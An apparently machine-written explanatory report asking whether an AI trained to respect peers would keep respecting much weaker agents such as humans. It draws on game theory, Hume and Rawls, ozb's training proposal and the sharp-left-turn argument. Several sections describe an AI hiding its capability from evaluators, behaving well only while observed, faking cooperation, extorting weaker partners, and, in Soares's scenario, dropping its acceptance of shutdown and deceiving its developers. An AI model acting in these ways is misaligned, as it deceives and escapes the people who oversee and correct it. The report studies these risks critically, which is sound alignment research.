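# Would an AI that learned to respect other agents still respect them once it is far more capable than they are?

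## The question, and what an agent may have learned from dealing with equals

Whether people who treat their equals decently would still do so after a large gain in power is an old question in moral philosophy, and it has recently become a practical one for people who build artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a developer trains an AI agent, meaning a program that plans and acts towards goals, in a simulated market. The other traders are about as capable as the agent, and they remember who cheated them and refuse to deal with cheats again. After many thousands of rounds, the agent keeps nearly every agreement it makes. The developer then moves it to a second market, where its partners can neither detect cheating nor punish it. The agent's good record comes entirely from the first market, where cheats lost trading partners.

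People may one day be in the same position as the partners in the second market. An AI system learns how to behave while humans can still check and correct it. If it later becomes far better than humans at planning and acting, their safety will depend partly on what it learned in that earlier period.

In this report, an agent shows *respect* for others if it does not harm, deceive or coerce them, keeps its agreements with them and gives weight to their interests. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations. A *peer* is an agent of about equal capability, and an *overseer* is a person or system that trains, checks or can correct the agent. The *capability gap* is the difference between what a *stronger agent* and a *weaker agent* can plan, predict and bring about. *Structural power* comes from the rules of a situation alone, so a player who moves last or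 may take without limit has it even if they are no cleverer than the rest.

The move from one market to the other is a *distribution shift*, the machine-learning term for a difference between the situations an agent was trained in and those it meets later. Such a shift can expose goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

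### New options, or a new mind

A capability gap can arise because an agent's new partners are weaker than those it trained with, or because the agent itself has become more capable. In the first case, the agent is the same and only its options have changed. It can now break an agreement without losing future business. In the second case, it gains the same options, but its growth may also have changed what it wants or how it sees the others. A trader that now understands vastly more might reconsider what promises are for. It might even stop seeing its old partners as parties to a deal, much as a beekeeper who takes honey doesn't think of the bees as having a contract.

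In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes making an AI more capable from giving it new options. He compares giving a very kind and honest person the chance to kill you and take your money with giving that person the same chance after they have taken a new intelligence-enhancing drug. He expects gains in capability to alter an AI's psychology more deeply and less predictably than new options do. He therefore advises raising an AI's capability only where it has no dangerous options, testing the more capable version thoroughly, and then widening its options. Making the two changes at different times helps, but either one could still go wrong.

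New options can cause trouble even if an agent's values stay the same. In a talk in September 2025, Carlsmith described an office worker who could embezzle money from an employer. The worker's honesty helps protect the money, but so do security measures, the law and the opinion of colleagues. If the worker could take the money without any consequences, and in many different ways, some of which didn't require lying, the money's safety would depend almost entirely on the worker's motives. Carlsmith worries that AI systems will come closer to that position as their power over humans grows.

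Carlsmith also gives an example that points the other way. His friend Bob has never had a gun and the chance to shoot him, but Carlsmith is confident that Bob wouldn't. He admits that the prospect of prison may be part of the reason. Still, the example seems right to me as a matter of ordinary judgment, since people do form well-founded beliefs about conduct they have never seen.

That confidence comes from knowing what sort of person Bob is, and from long experience of people in general. We lack this knowledge about the agent from the market, because several quite different dispositions would have produced the same record.

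### Four dispositions behind one record

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) points out that AI agents in a group may cooperate because they prefer to help one another, because their way of reasoning about decisions leads them to, or because they expect to meet again and care about their reputations. The mechanism determines what to expect of them under other conditions. Knowing the mechanism, rather than just that the agents cooperate, also helps developers decide which part of training to examine. Four possible mechanisms matter most for an agent whose partners are much weaker.

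*Regard for others* is a disposition to treat others' interests as mattering in themselves, whatever they can do in return. *Reciprocity* is a disposition to cooperate with those who can reward cooperation or punish its absence. The contrast goes back at least to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who imagined rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone feel their resentment. He concluded that humans would owe them gentle treatment but not justice, and that only "compassion and kindness" would restrain the strong. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac (2015) interprets Hume to mean that justice works among those who are vulnerable to each other, while humanity governs conduct towards those who pose no threat.

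Zagorac doubts that humanity in this sense protects the weak well enough. In Hume's version, people can feel it for all thinking beings, including animals, but they act on it mainly for those close to them, and it does not generally require anyone to act. An agent could likewise have real regard for others, but too little of it or for too few of them. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* mentions a preference for supporting one particular group as a possible source of cooperation. An agent that has only met peers may have come to care only about peers, and we could not discover this by watching it among peers, however long we watched.

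*Compliance under observation* is a disposition to behave well when someone able to notice and respond may be watching. Unlike reciprocity, it depends on the observer's strength rather than the partner's. An agent with this disposition would deal fairly with a helpless partner in front of a competent auditor, but would stop once it was sure the auditor had gone or could no longer follow what it was doing.

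A *learned human norm* is a rule or character that the agent copied from human text and example, such as not bullying the weak. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn first from huge amounts of human writing. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that they must therefore grasp ideas such as honesty and harmlessness very early, which makes these ideas more likely to shape their motives. He adds that a system can know what honesty is without caring about it, and he finds it quite plausible that the motives of current systems are strange underneath. Human writing also contains a great deal of contempt for the weak and many excuses for exploiting them, so whether the agent learned to respect the weak depends largely on which parts it copied.

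The table sets out what each disposition predicts when a breach would profit the agent.

| Disposition | Among equals | Towards a partner who can neither detect nor punish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Regard for others | Keeps agreements | Keeps them, if the agent still counts the partner as someone whose interests matter |
| Reciprocity | Keeps agreements | Breaks them |
| Compliance under observation | Keeps agreements | Keeps them only while a capable observer may be watching |
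| Learned human norm | Keeps agreements | Depends on the norm: a rule of honesty towards everyone holds, a rule of honesty towards one's own kind does not |

A real agent may well have a mixture of these, and the list is incomplete. For example, some theories of rational choice recommend cooperating with close copies of oneself, though they disagree about exactly when. Cooperation on that basis would probably also fade as the partner became less like the agent.

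More training among equals does not help, because it would reward all four dispositions alike, as the middle column shows. To tell them apart or to favour one, a developer has to include weak partners.

### A proposal to train among unequals

In 2023 a pseudonymous writer, ozb, suggested doing roughly that in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI safety. The post was tentative, as ozb acknowledged. It proposed training agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour by rewarding results, in a simulated world where agents differ wildly in intelligence. Nearly every agent could assume that it would eventually meet one much smarter than itself. Agents would need each other's help to get food, but would rarely have to compete for it. The rewards would favour tit-for-tat, which answers cooperation with cooperation and betrayal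 with betrayal, with a tilt towards cooperation. Weaker agents could also join forces against a stronger one.

In the discussion that followed, ozb added details to the design. An agent would be the smartest for a while, until a smarter one arrived and treated it according to how it had treated less intelligent agents. Agents might even be reincarnated without knowing how intelligent they would be in their next life. The aim was an AI that values other agents regardless of their intelligence, and so treats humans as it would want a more intelligent being to treat it.

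The proposal does put weak partners into training, which the market in the opening case lacked. But the reasons it gives agents for respecting the weak are self-interested: the weak can combine, and a superior may be on the way. Nobody in this world is so weak that they can never repay or retaliate, even with help, so a purely reciprocal agent would earn the same rewards as one with regard for others. The two would act differently only towards someone that weak. The hope is that agents would come to value the weak for their own sake anyway, and they might, though the rewards do not require it.

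One of several objections from commenters was that an AI that keeps learning after training will notice if it can do perfectly well without human cooperation, and that an AI unable to revise its beliefs would hardly count as generally intelligent. The AI could also revise its expectation of meeting a superior, which holds in the simulation only because the designer arranged it. ozb replied that the simulation would train just a "conscience", which would then stay fixed and supply goals to a separate part that keeps learning. The critic accepted that this removed the immediate problem. But the fixed conscience would still have to recognise whom it should respect and what respecting them involves, in a world far richer than the simulation, while a possibly much smarter component does the thinking.

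Another objection was that agents can fake cooperation. Real choices are seldom just between cooperating and defecting, and an agent can look helpful while putting in little effort, or deceive whoever is checking. To do this, it only needs to be smarter than those who take the time to look closely. One commenter recalled Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs played a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, and said that some entrants mostly played tit-for-tat but defected when they could get away with it. An agent like that could do well in the proposed training while cheating only those not smart enough to catch it.

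ozb granted that an arms race between deceivers and detectors would follow, as it has among humans, but argued that "genuine altruism is computationally hard to fake". Having some of the real thing would then be the cheaper course, above all where cooperation pays well and resources are plentiful. This is a reasonable argument about peers. It weakens as a capability gap widens, because how hard it is to fake altruism depends on who is looking. A pretence that would never get past an equal may cost a much stronger agent almost nothing. The commenter also doubted that the trained conduct would last in a world with scarcer resources and smaller rewards for cooperation.

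The most troubling objection, to my mind the one that goes deepest, concerns who counts as an agent.

A commenter asked what would happen once an AI became smart enough to think of humans as humans think of ants. ozb had defined an agent, from the AI's point of view, as anything that responds to incentives, can communicate its intentions, and can help or harm the AI. Under that definition, people would stop counting as agents once they could no longer help or harm a very capable AI, which is when they would be most vulnerable to it. The definition can also be too broad, because an AI might build many small, compliant AIs and count their approval as the approval of others. ozb conceded that this was a fair point.

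ozb later added a rule to protect humans explicitly. Some agents in the simulation would be copyable and would come back after death, while others, standing in for humans, would not, and every agent would lose points whenever one that could not return died. That gives the weak some protection that does not depend on their strength. It also moves away from the original idea of valuing agents in general, and the AI would still have to recognise actual humans as members of the protected class.

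### Why the evidence is indirect

The obvious test is to give a far more capable agent real power over weaker ones and watch what it does. Carlsmith explains why nobody can safely run this test when it would mean giving an AI power over humanity. To learn whether an AI would turn down a chance to take control, people would have to give it the chance, and if it accepted they could not go back and retrain it. He calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Testers can stage a false opportunity instead, but an agent more capable than they are may recognise it as false and behave well until a real one comes. Safe tests also become scarcer as AIs become more capable. For example, an AI that is very good at manipulation may be dangerous even to talk to at length.

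*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a further obstacle, which is that a highly capable AI may hide its capability from evaluators. In the model, an AI is misaligned with probability π, whether or not it is highly capable. Letting a highly capable AI continue gives humans a positive payoff A if it is aligned and a negative payoff B if it is misaligned. The model assumes that (1 − π)A + πB < 0, so humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and an AI that shows its capability gets nothing. Hiding reduces the AI's payoff by ζ, and evaluation detects the hiding with probability η. If the AI gains V when humans let it continue, it does better by hiding whenever (1 − η)V > ζ.

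An aligned AI has at least as much reason to hide its capability as a misaligned one, because it also values the good it could do for humans. Both kinds therefore hide, and humans learn nothing from evaluation about which capable AIs are misaligned. The payoffs are assumed rather than observed in real systems, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that humans halt every AI they know to be highly capable. Even so, it shows how an AI with no ill will could spoil a test by concealing what it can do.

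The remaining evidence is indirect. Researchers can use game theory to work out how a self-interested agent would treat a partner who cannot hit back, and more general arguments to consider whether values develop along with capability. They can test whether trained goals carry over to new situations, and whether learning agents exploit weaker learners. They can also put a language model in charge of others in a simulated society, pair a stronger model with a weaker one, or have a weaker model judge a stronger one. Finally, they can look at how people and animals treat those they have power over.

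Each of these is a proxy for only part of the case. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), for example, reports that cooperation among language-model agents sharing a resource fell further as one of them received more structural power. This is some evidence of what an agent does with new options, but little evidence of how greater understanding would affect its values, because changing the rules does not make a model more capable.

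*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* raises a broader doubt about experiments on present systems. It argues that the classic worries concern agents that model the world and pursue aims in it as humans do, but with inhuman processing power and inhuman values. On this view, the claim that current training methods produce such agents is a strong one with little evidence behind it. If the doubt is sound, it weakens discouraging results as much as reassuring ones. It matters less for game theory, whose conclusions apply to any agent that meets their assumptions, however the agent was made.

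## What game theory says about cooperation between unequals

Whether a purely reciprocal agent keeps treating a partner well after becoming more powerful depends on whether it gains more by cooperating or by cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how weak the partner can become before cheating brings the larger gain.

The standard model is the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players repeatedly choose, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns a reward R, usually 3 points. If both defect, each earns P = 1. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation payoff T = 5 and the other earns S = 0. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the two conditions these payoffs satisfy. The first, T > R > P > S, makes defection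 the better choice in any single round, whatever the partner does. The second, 2R > T + S, makes steady cooperation better for the pair than taking turns to exploit each other.

Two rational players who meet only once will both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If they play repeatedly, each can respond to a defection in later rounds. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes how this "shadow of the future" can make conditional cooperation rational even without outside enforcement.

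### Why patient equals keep their agreements

Two equals might each cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Each player gives the next round a weight δ, between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. δ is low for a player who is impatient or expects the dealings to end soon.

A player who always cooperates earns R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, or R/(1 − δ). A player who cheats earns T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement pays at least as well as breaking it when

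R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the usual payoffs, that is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A player who values the next round at least half as much as this one has no reason to cheat. At δ = 0.9 the choice is lopsided, with 30 points for keeping faith and 14 for cheating.

Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If both players defect from the start, neither has a reason to switch, because whoever cooperates first gets 0 instead of 1. The patience threshold also depends entirely on the partner's power to cut a defector's payoff per round from 3 to 1.

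### A partner who can hit back only a little

What if the partner can cut that income only part of the way? The following extension of the model is an illustration and not a published result. Let k be the share of a peer's retaliation that a weaker agent can inflict. After cheating, the stronger agent earns R − k(R − P) in each later round. If k = 1 the partner is as dangerous as a peer, and if k = 0 the cheat's later income doesn't suffer at all. Cooperation pays when

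k ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

At δ = 0.9 and the usual payoffs, the threshold is about 0.11, so a patient agent has a selfish reason to cooperate with a partner who can do only a ninth of the damage that an equal could. Weaker partners can also pool their strength. Ten partners who can each inflict 0.02 of a peer's retaliation would inflict 0.2 if they acted together, which is well above the threshold.

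The result depends on what k includes. If a weaker partner notices only one breach in five, and can then do half the damage a peer could, its effective k is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, just below the threshold. A partner who seldom understands what the stronger agent is doing may be no safer than one who understands everything but can't retaliate, even if the first could hurt that agent badly.

A larger capability gap may also raise the temptation, because a stronger agent can take more at one go. With δ = 0.9 the threshold is (T − 3)/18. It reaches one half when T = 12 and 1 when T = 21, and above that even the full retaliation of a peer would not deter the agent. The weaker partner may meanwhile have less to offer. If mutual cooperation were worth only 1.5 points a round to the stronger agent, with T back at 5, the threshold would be about 0.78. (Changes this large break the condition 2R > T + S,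 so equals might do better by taking turns. The stronger agent's choice between keeping and breaking the agreement stays the same.)

The formula also assumes that the agent cheats once and then goes back to ordinary dealings. An agent whose partner cannot stop it might cheat in every round. Its payoff in each later round would then be T − k(T − P), and it would do at least as well by cooperating only if k ≥ (T − R)/(δ(T − P)). The table compares the two cases at the usual payoffs.

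| Weight of the next round (δ) | Least k that deters a single theft | Least k that deters repeated theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

A very patient agent will hardly ever risk a single theft, however weak its partner is. Patience does much less to deter repeated theft, and a partner with less than half of a peer's power to retaliate has no protection against it, no matter how patient the agent is. Being able to prevent a second theft, for example by changing the locks or leaving, may therefore matter more to a weak partner than the stronger agent's patience.

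### Extortion

A stronger agent may do better by keeping its partner cooperating and taking most of the profit than by cheating outright. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, some simple strategies can force such terms on a partner. Game theorists generally assumed this was impossible until Press and Dyson proved otherwise in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012).

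Their strategies depend only on the result of the previous round, so each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result. Here is their example of a three-to-one extortion strategy.

| Result of the last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13, about 85% |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26, about 27% |
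| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, the extorter's average gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 will be three times the partner's gain. The partner does best by cooperating every time. The extorter then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average and defects in the other 4, so it earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73 a round. The partner earns (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91. Press and Dyson give the same scores, which amount to gains of 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one.

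Press and Dyson prove the general result with determinants, which is why they call this family *zero-determinant strategies*. A shorter argument starts from the fact that the extorter's rate of cooperation settles down over a long game, so the round-to-round rises and falls in its chance of cooperating cancel out. Press and Dyson chose the four probabilities so that each rise or fall is proportional to the extorter's gain above 1, minus three times the partner's gain above 1.

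After mutual cooperation, for instance, both players have gained 2. The difference is 2 − (3 × 2) = −4, so the extorter's chance of cooperating falls by 4/26, from 1 to 11/13. When only the extorter has defected, the gains are 4 and −1. The difference is 4 − (3 × −1) = 7, so the chance rises from 0 to 7/26. These changes average out to zero, so the differences must too, which gives the three-to-one ratio.

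This argument doesn't depend on the partner's strategy, so a more elaborate strategy cannot break the ratio. Press and Dyson also prove that a partner gains no advantage from a longer memory. Extortion requires one player to understand the game and commit to a strategy while the other merely adapts. The adapting player, which they call "evolutionary", adjusts its play to raise its own score without considering that the other player has a strategy and could change it. They simulated five-to-one extortion of such a player, which improved in small steps under ten different rules for choosing the steps. Every run ended with the extorter at its maximum score of about 3.94, while the partner's best score was about 1.59.

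A partner who does understand the situation can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope that the extorter will reduce its demand. The game then becomes an ultimatum, in which one side proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both worse off. Refusal works only if the extorter notices and is willing to change its strategy. If the extorter has fixed its strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", refusing lowers the partner's payoff and achieves nothing.

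A player who knows these strategies can control its partner even more directly, by setting the partner's average score anywhere between 1 and 3, whatever the partner does, although it cannot set its own. By raising and lowering that score, it could reward whatever behaviour it liked and so steer how the partner learns. Two players who both know the method can instead agree to set each other's score at 3, which is the fair result.

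Extortion can easily pass for a healthy relationship if we check only whether the two agents are still dealing with each other. The weaker agent cooperates in every round and earns more than it would from mutual defection, and the stronger agent cooperates most of the time.

An extorter still has to leave its partner something, because it needs the partner's cooperation. As the share it demands grows, its best score approaches 4.33 and the partner's approaches 1, at which point the partner has no reason to cooperate. An agent that could do the partner's work itself would not have even that limit.

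### When generosity pays better

Zero-determinant strategies can be extortionate or generous. An extorter never scores less than its partner, but it may earn less than it could have by being generous, which means bearing the larger share of the loss whenever the pair falls short of full cooperation. How partners respond determines which form earns more.

Experiments with people conflict on whether extortion earns more than generosity. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, in which extortion subdued human players but generosity earned more. People cooperated with extorters only half as often as with generous players. In the 2015 experiment, extortion earned more, and the paper's explanation is that the earlier subjects may have had too little opportunity to learn. If that is right, people resist extortion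 at first and give in once they learn that resisting doesn't benefit them. That would be bad for a weaker party in a long relationship with a stronger one, though two conflicting experiments are weak evidence for it.

Extortion does worse when extorters meet each other. If each of two players insists on three times the other's gain, the only result that satisfies both is no gain, so each earns 1. Two generous players earn 3 each. Extortion therefore becomes less successful as it spreads through a population whose members copy successful strategies.

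*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) describes how extortion can help end universal defection. An extorter earns no less than constant defectors when it plays against them, so extorters may become more common through neutral drift, which can overturn a population of defectors. In simulations that allow the full range of strategies, evolution tends to favour generous ones.

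Tit-for-tat also works against extorters. It holds the two players' long-run scores equal, and the only equal scores compatible with three-to-one extortion are 1 and 1, so neither the extorter nor the player resisting it gains anything. Young (2017), in *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied the version in which players take turns and also found tit-for-tat an efficient defence.

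More recent searches have found other strategies that cooperate but are not easy to exploit. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* examined strategies that base each move on the previous three rounds. A tiny fraction were "friendly rivals", which cooperate with their own kind but never let a partner outscore them, and one of these outcompeted other strategies in simulated evolution. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, learning programs found a reciprocal strategy based on the previous two rounds that outscored many others and raised cooperation in the population it joined.

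In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that performed well across all the settings.

These results don't show that a much stronger agent will find generosity profitable. The players in these contests differ in memory and cunning, but they can all do equal harm by defecting. Generosity and reciprocity do well there because partners can resist exploitation and strategies can spread by imitation. With a partner who simply adapts, the three-to-one extorter earns 3.73 a round, while a generous player earns 3. Experiments can test whether agents trained by reinforcement learning discover extortion on their own.

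### Justice among those who can hurt one another

Philosophers reached a similar result without the algebra. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined creatures to whom humans would owe kindness but not justice. These creatures have a k of zero. Hume then applied the idea to history. He wrote that the great superiority of Europeans over the Indians had tempted Europeans to imagine themselves in the humans' position toward the creatures, and to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity.

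Hume's remark adds a point the model leaves out, which is that a stronger agent acts on its estimate of k. If it underestimates weaker agents, it will cheat them even where cooperating would serve it better, and they may have to fight to prove their strength.

The American philosopher John Rawls took up Hume's idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), calling the conditions in which questions of justice arise at all the "circumstances of justice". One of these is that people have roughly similar powers of body and mind, or at least that nobody can dominate the rest. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay on how advanced civilisations might treat one another, makes a related distinction. It describes a norm as lasting because several parties expect one another to comply, and counts a rule as domination if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it at almost no loss to itself.

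If justice is only a bargain for mutual advantage, it does not cover beings with nothing to contribute. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier, who defended a theory of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), accepted this conclusion. Most people find it very hard to accept. A newborn baby can neither repay nor punish its parents, yet hardly anyone thinks this weakens its claim to protection. The usual reply is that duties to the weak need another basis, such as their capacity to suffer or the fact that they have their own lives to lead.

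Rawls asked which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or place in society. A strong person who doesn't know that they are strong has a reason to protect the weak. ozb's proposal to reincarnate agents at an unknown level of intelligence is similar. But the veil is a thought experiment, and an agent outside it knows how strong it is. It will act on what it would have chosen in ignorance only if it already cares about fairness.

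Game theory can represent an agent that cares about its partner's payoff. Suppose, as an illustration, that the agent adds a fraction w of its partner's payoff to its own. It plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner who cooperates and can never retaliate. If the agent cooperates, both players receive R, and its total is R + wR. If it cheats, it receives T and its partner receives S, so its total is T + wS. The agent therefore cooperates if w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is two thirds at the usual payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and S = 0.

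This threshold doesn't depend on k or δ, so it holds however helpless the partner is. It also sets how much regard for others is needed. An agent that gives its partner's interests a tenth of the weight of its own would cooperate with patient equals but exploit a helpless partner at the first opportunity.

### The possibility of a superior

Another selfish reason for an agent to treat the weak well is that a more powerful agent may one day judge it by its record. ozb's simulation relied on this reason.

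Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, attributed a "Meta-Golden Rule" to I. J. Good, the mathematician who described a machine clever enough to design even cleverer ones. Vinge paraphrased the rule as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find Good's original text. He called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and wrote that most of his friends did not believe it because the game-theoretic payoff was so hard to state.

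A rough statement of the payoff is possible. Let p be the chance that a superior will one day judge the agent by how it treated the weak, L the loss if the verdict is bad, and g what the agent would gain by exploiting them now. Restraint pays when

p × L > g.

In a hypothetical chain of civilisations, each discovers the one below it. A civilisation that exploits its inferior raises its own payoff from 2 to 3 and lowers the inferior's from 2 to 0. The gain g is 1 and the loss L is 2, so restraint pays if p is above one half.

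If every civilisation exploits the one below it, none can gain by being the only one to treat its inferior well, so exploitation is stable. It is also stable for each civilisation to treat its inferior well unless that inferior has mistreated others without cause, provided that each thinks it likely enough that another stands above it. Under this rule, a civilisation gives up 1 by treating its inferior well, but if it has a superior, it gets 2 from that superior instead of 0.

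The words "without cause" matter because if a superior counted all harsh treatment as a fault, nobody could punish an exploiter without ruining their own record, and the threat of punishment would no longer be credible. The superior therefore has to know why an agent treated another harshly, which requires knowing the other agent's record too.

The case for restraint becomes much stronger when the agent has a great deal to lose. An AI that had spread across many star systems might give up a millionth of its resources by leaving humanity alone. If a bad verdict would make it lose everything, restraint would be worthwhile as long as the chance that a judge exists was more than one in a million. *It's a 'superrational' extension of the proven optimality of cooperation*, a forum post, makes a similar argument and calls the idea "vertical reciprocity". It argues that no newcomer to a universe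 13.8 billion years old can be confident of being the strongest, and that a single encounter with a stronger enemy could be fatal. Keeping humans on a small protected "island" would be a small sacrifice compared with that danger.

The post also claims that agents can cooperate without meeting. Each can work out which rule would suit agents at every level of capability and follow it, expecting others to reason the same way. The post argues against powerful AIs forming a club that admits only members above a certain level, because drawing such a line gives stronger agents a precedent for drawing a higher one, and it concludes that the only safe rule is one that covers everybody.

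This is a serious argument, and it doesn't assume that superiors are kind. Each superior has the same reason to keep the rule, because it may have a superior too. But the argument requires a strong assumption about p.

As an agent becomes more capable, it has fewer possible superiors. It also learns more about its surroundings, and if it keeps finding nobody stronger, its estimate of p should fall. One commenter imagined a lion responding to a warning about dragons: "I see no Dragons, only a big empty universe." The post's author answered that a dragon might be very far away, or too advanced for the lion to detect. That possibility keeps p above zero, but the agent would have little evidence of what an undetectable judge wants.

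An agent that discounts the future also gives less weight to a loss the later it comes. At a discount rate of 0.01% a year, a loss 100,000 years away has less than one twenty-thousandth of its full weight. An agent that doesn't discount the future wouldn't have this problem.

Another commenter raised a problem that could make the rule fail for every agent. An agent sure that it is the strongest has no reason to follow the rule. If the weaker agents know which one that is, they can work out that the second strongest gains nothing from a good record, because the strongest will exploit it anyway. The third strongest can then expect no reward for good conduct either, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker agent in turn. The rule survives only if every agent stays uncertain about whether it is the strongest. The commenter compared the difficulty to a well-known logical paradox and could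 not see how to resolve it.

Even if an AI did have a superior, that superior might not care how the AI had treated weaker agents. *What can we say about the cosmic host* reviews the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal that the preferences of the most powerful civilisations might amount to norms for everyone else. It lists several kinds of advanced civilisation that would make poor judges. Some might not care what happens elsewhere. Others might hide for fear of attack, or lie dormant for billions of years until the universe has cooled and computing takes less energy.

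A superior might also punish kindness to the weak. It might despise an agent for wasting resources on them, or prefer to deal with one that had already removed possible rivals. The p in the inequality is therefore the chance of a judge that rewards kindness minus the chance of an equally powerful one that punishes it. If those chances are 2 per cent and 1.5 per cent, the case for restraint rests on a p of only 0.5 per cent. With no evidence about superiors, nobody can say with confidence which chance is larger.

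Cooperation without contact applies in fewer cases than the forum post suggests. It relies on the parties reasoning alike, so that one agent's choice is evidence of what another will choose. A commenter on another forum post, *Acausal normalcy*, notes that one well-known form of the idea extends only to agents whose decisions are linked to one's own in this way. *What can we say about the cosmic host* adds that how much agents should cooperate under this idea depends on how similar they are. Humans and a vastly more capable AI might be very unlike each other.

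Like ozb's proposal, the rule leaves it unclear who counts. A commenter on the vertical-reciprocity post asked whether humans trade reliably with mosquitoes or buffalo. The author replied that true care would extend to all agents, including mosquitoes. Humans don't meet that standard. A superior that applied it would judge most human conduct badly, and an AI that mistreated humans could claim to be following established practice.

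The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found the same gap in the ordinary Golden Rule. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he pointed out that A and B may differ in their circumstances, or even their natures, in ways that make it wrong for A to treat B as B may rightly treat A. People rely on such differences to justify keeping a dog on a lead. An AI could likewise use them to justify treating humans differently from how humans may treat it, and a superior that resembled the AI more than it resembled humans might agree.

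Even if the argument succeeds, it may protect humans very little. An agent that treats them well only to avoid a bad verdict will look for the least it can do. It might keep a few thousand people comfortable on a reserve and hide from the judge whatever it did to the rest. This is the compliance under observation described in the previous section, except that the observer is hypothetical rather than human. The forum post more or less concedes that an AI with doubts might do only enough to avoid the worst verdict, leaving humans with neither an apocalypse nor a utopia.

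Some people have begun to make the case to AI systems directly. *Epistle to the Successor* (2025) is a letter asking future AIs to be "nice" to life on Earth, and its introduction raises the question of which impartial arguments for niceness very different minds might understand. One reasonable argument to include is that the AI may itself have a superior. As far as anyone can now tell, though, this gives a very capable agent a reason to hesitate before destroying the weak, and much less reason to treat them as Good's rule would require.

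### What pays and what a trained agent does

All these results concern agents that choose whatever best serves their own goals. A trained agent may not choose this way. Training among equals rewards keeping agreements, and it may leave the agent with habits that don't depend on k or δ. The agent might then keep agreements with helpless partners even when it would gain more by breaking them. It might equally retaliate against weak partners when it would gain more by forgiving them.

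*The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) restates Press and Dyson's finding that the best reply to an extorter is to cooperate every time. The people in Hilbe's experiment often defected instead, which cost them money. They may have been angry, or may not have worked out what they were facing. Either way, the theorem is correct about the best reply, but it did not predict what they did.

Game theory predicts an agent's conduct better when training has directly rewarded that conduct. If a developer trains an agent for long enough among partners with a k of 0.05, and cheating them earns more reward, the agent will probably learn to cheat them. If every partner in training had a k of 1, the calculations show what the agent could gain by treating a weaker partner differently, but whether it would do so depends on what it came to want during training and whether greater capability would change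 that.

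## Arguments about whether values keep pace with growing capability

Suppose the market agent from the opening example really cares about keeping its promises, and then becomes far more intelligent than anyone it trades with. Researchers have argued since at least 2022 about whether such an agent would still care, mostly by reasoning from human evolution and from how AI training works. They use *alignment* to mean the match between a system's goals and those its developers intended, and they ask whether alignment *generalises*, or carries over to new situations, as well as capability does.

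### The sharp left turn

The best-known pessimistic argument comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that some AI will eventually become good at fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this change the "sharp left turn" and does not expect the AI to keep behaving well after it.

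Soares begins with how AIs become capable. He argues that very different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, because the same simple logic underlies those lessons. An AI that reasons badly will do worse at chess, programming and bridge design, so training on any of them pushes it towards reasoning well. He compares general capability to a well that learning systems slide into from many starting points.

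An AI's abilities don't determine what it uses them for. Two minds can be equally good at physics while one wants to cure diseases and the other wants to cover the planet in solar panels. When a bridge falls down, its builders can learn that they had a false belief, but wrong goals don't get corrected in the same way. Soares thinks no similar process draws an AI's goals towards the ones people intended.

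Growing capability may even undo good habits. If an AI has learned to let its operators switch it off, that habit interferes with almost any goal, since the AI can achieve little once it is off. Soares imagines a company whose AI lets certain characters remove it from computer games, avoids stripping the landscape in Minecraft and answers moral questions correctly. After the sharp left turn in this scenario, the AI's training against wishful thinking still works, but its training to accept shutdown fails, and it becomes willing to deceive the company when that is useful.

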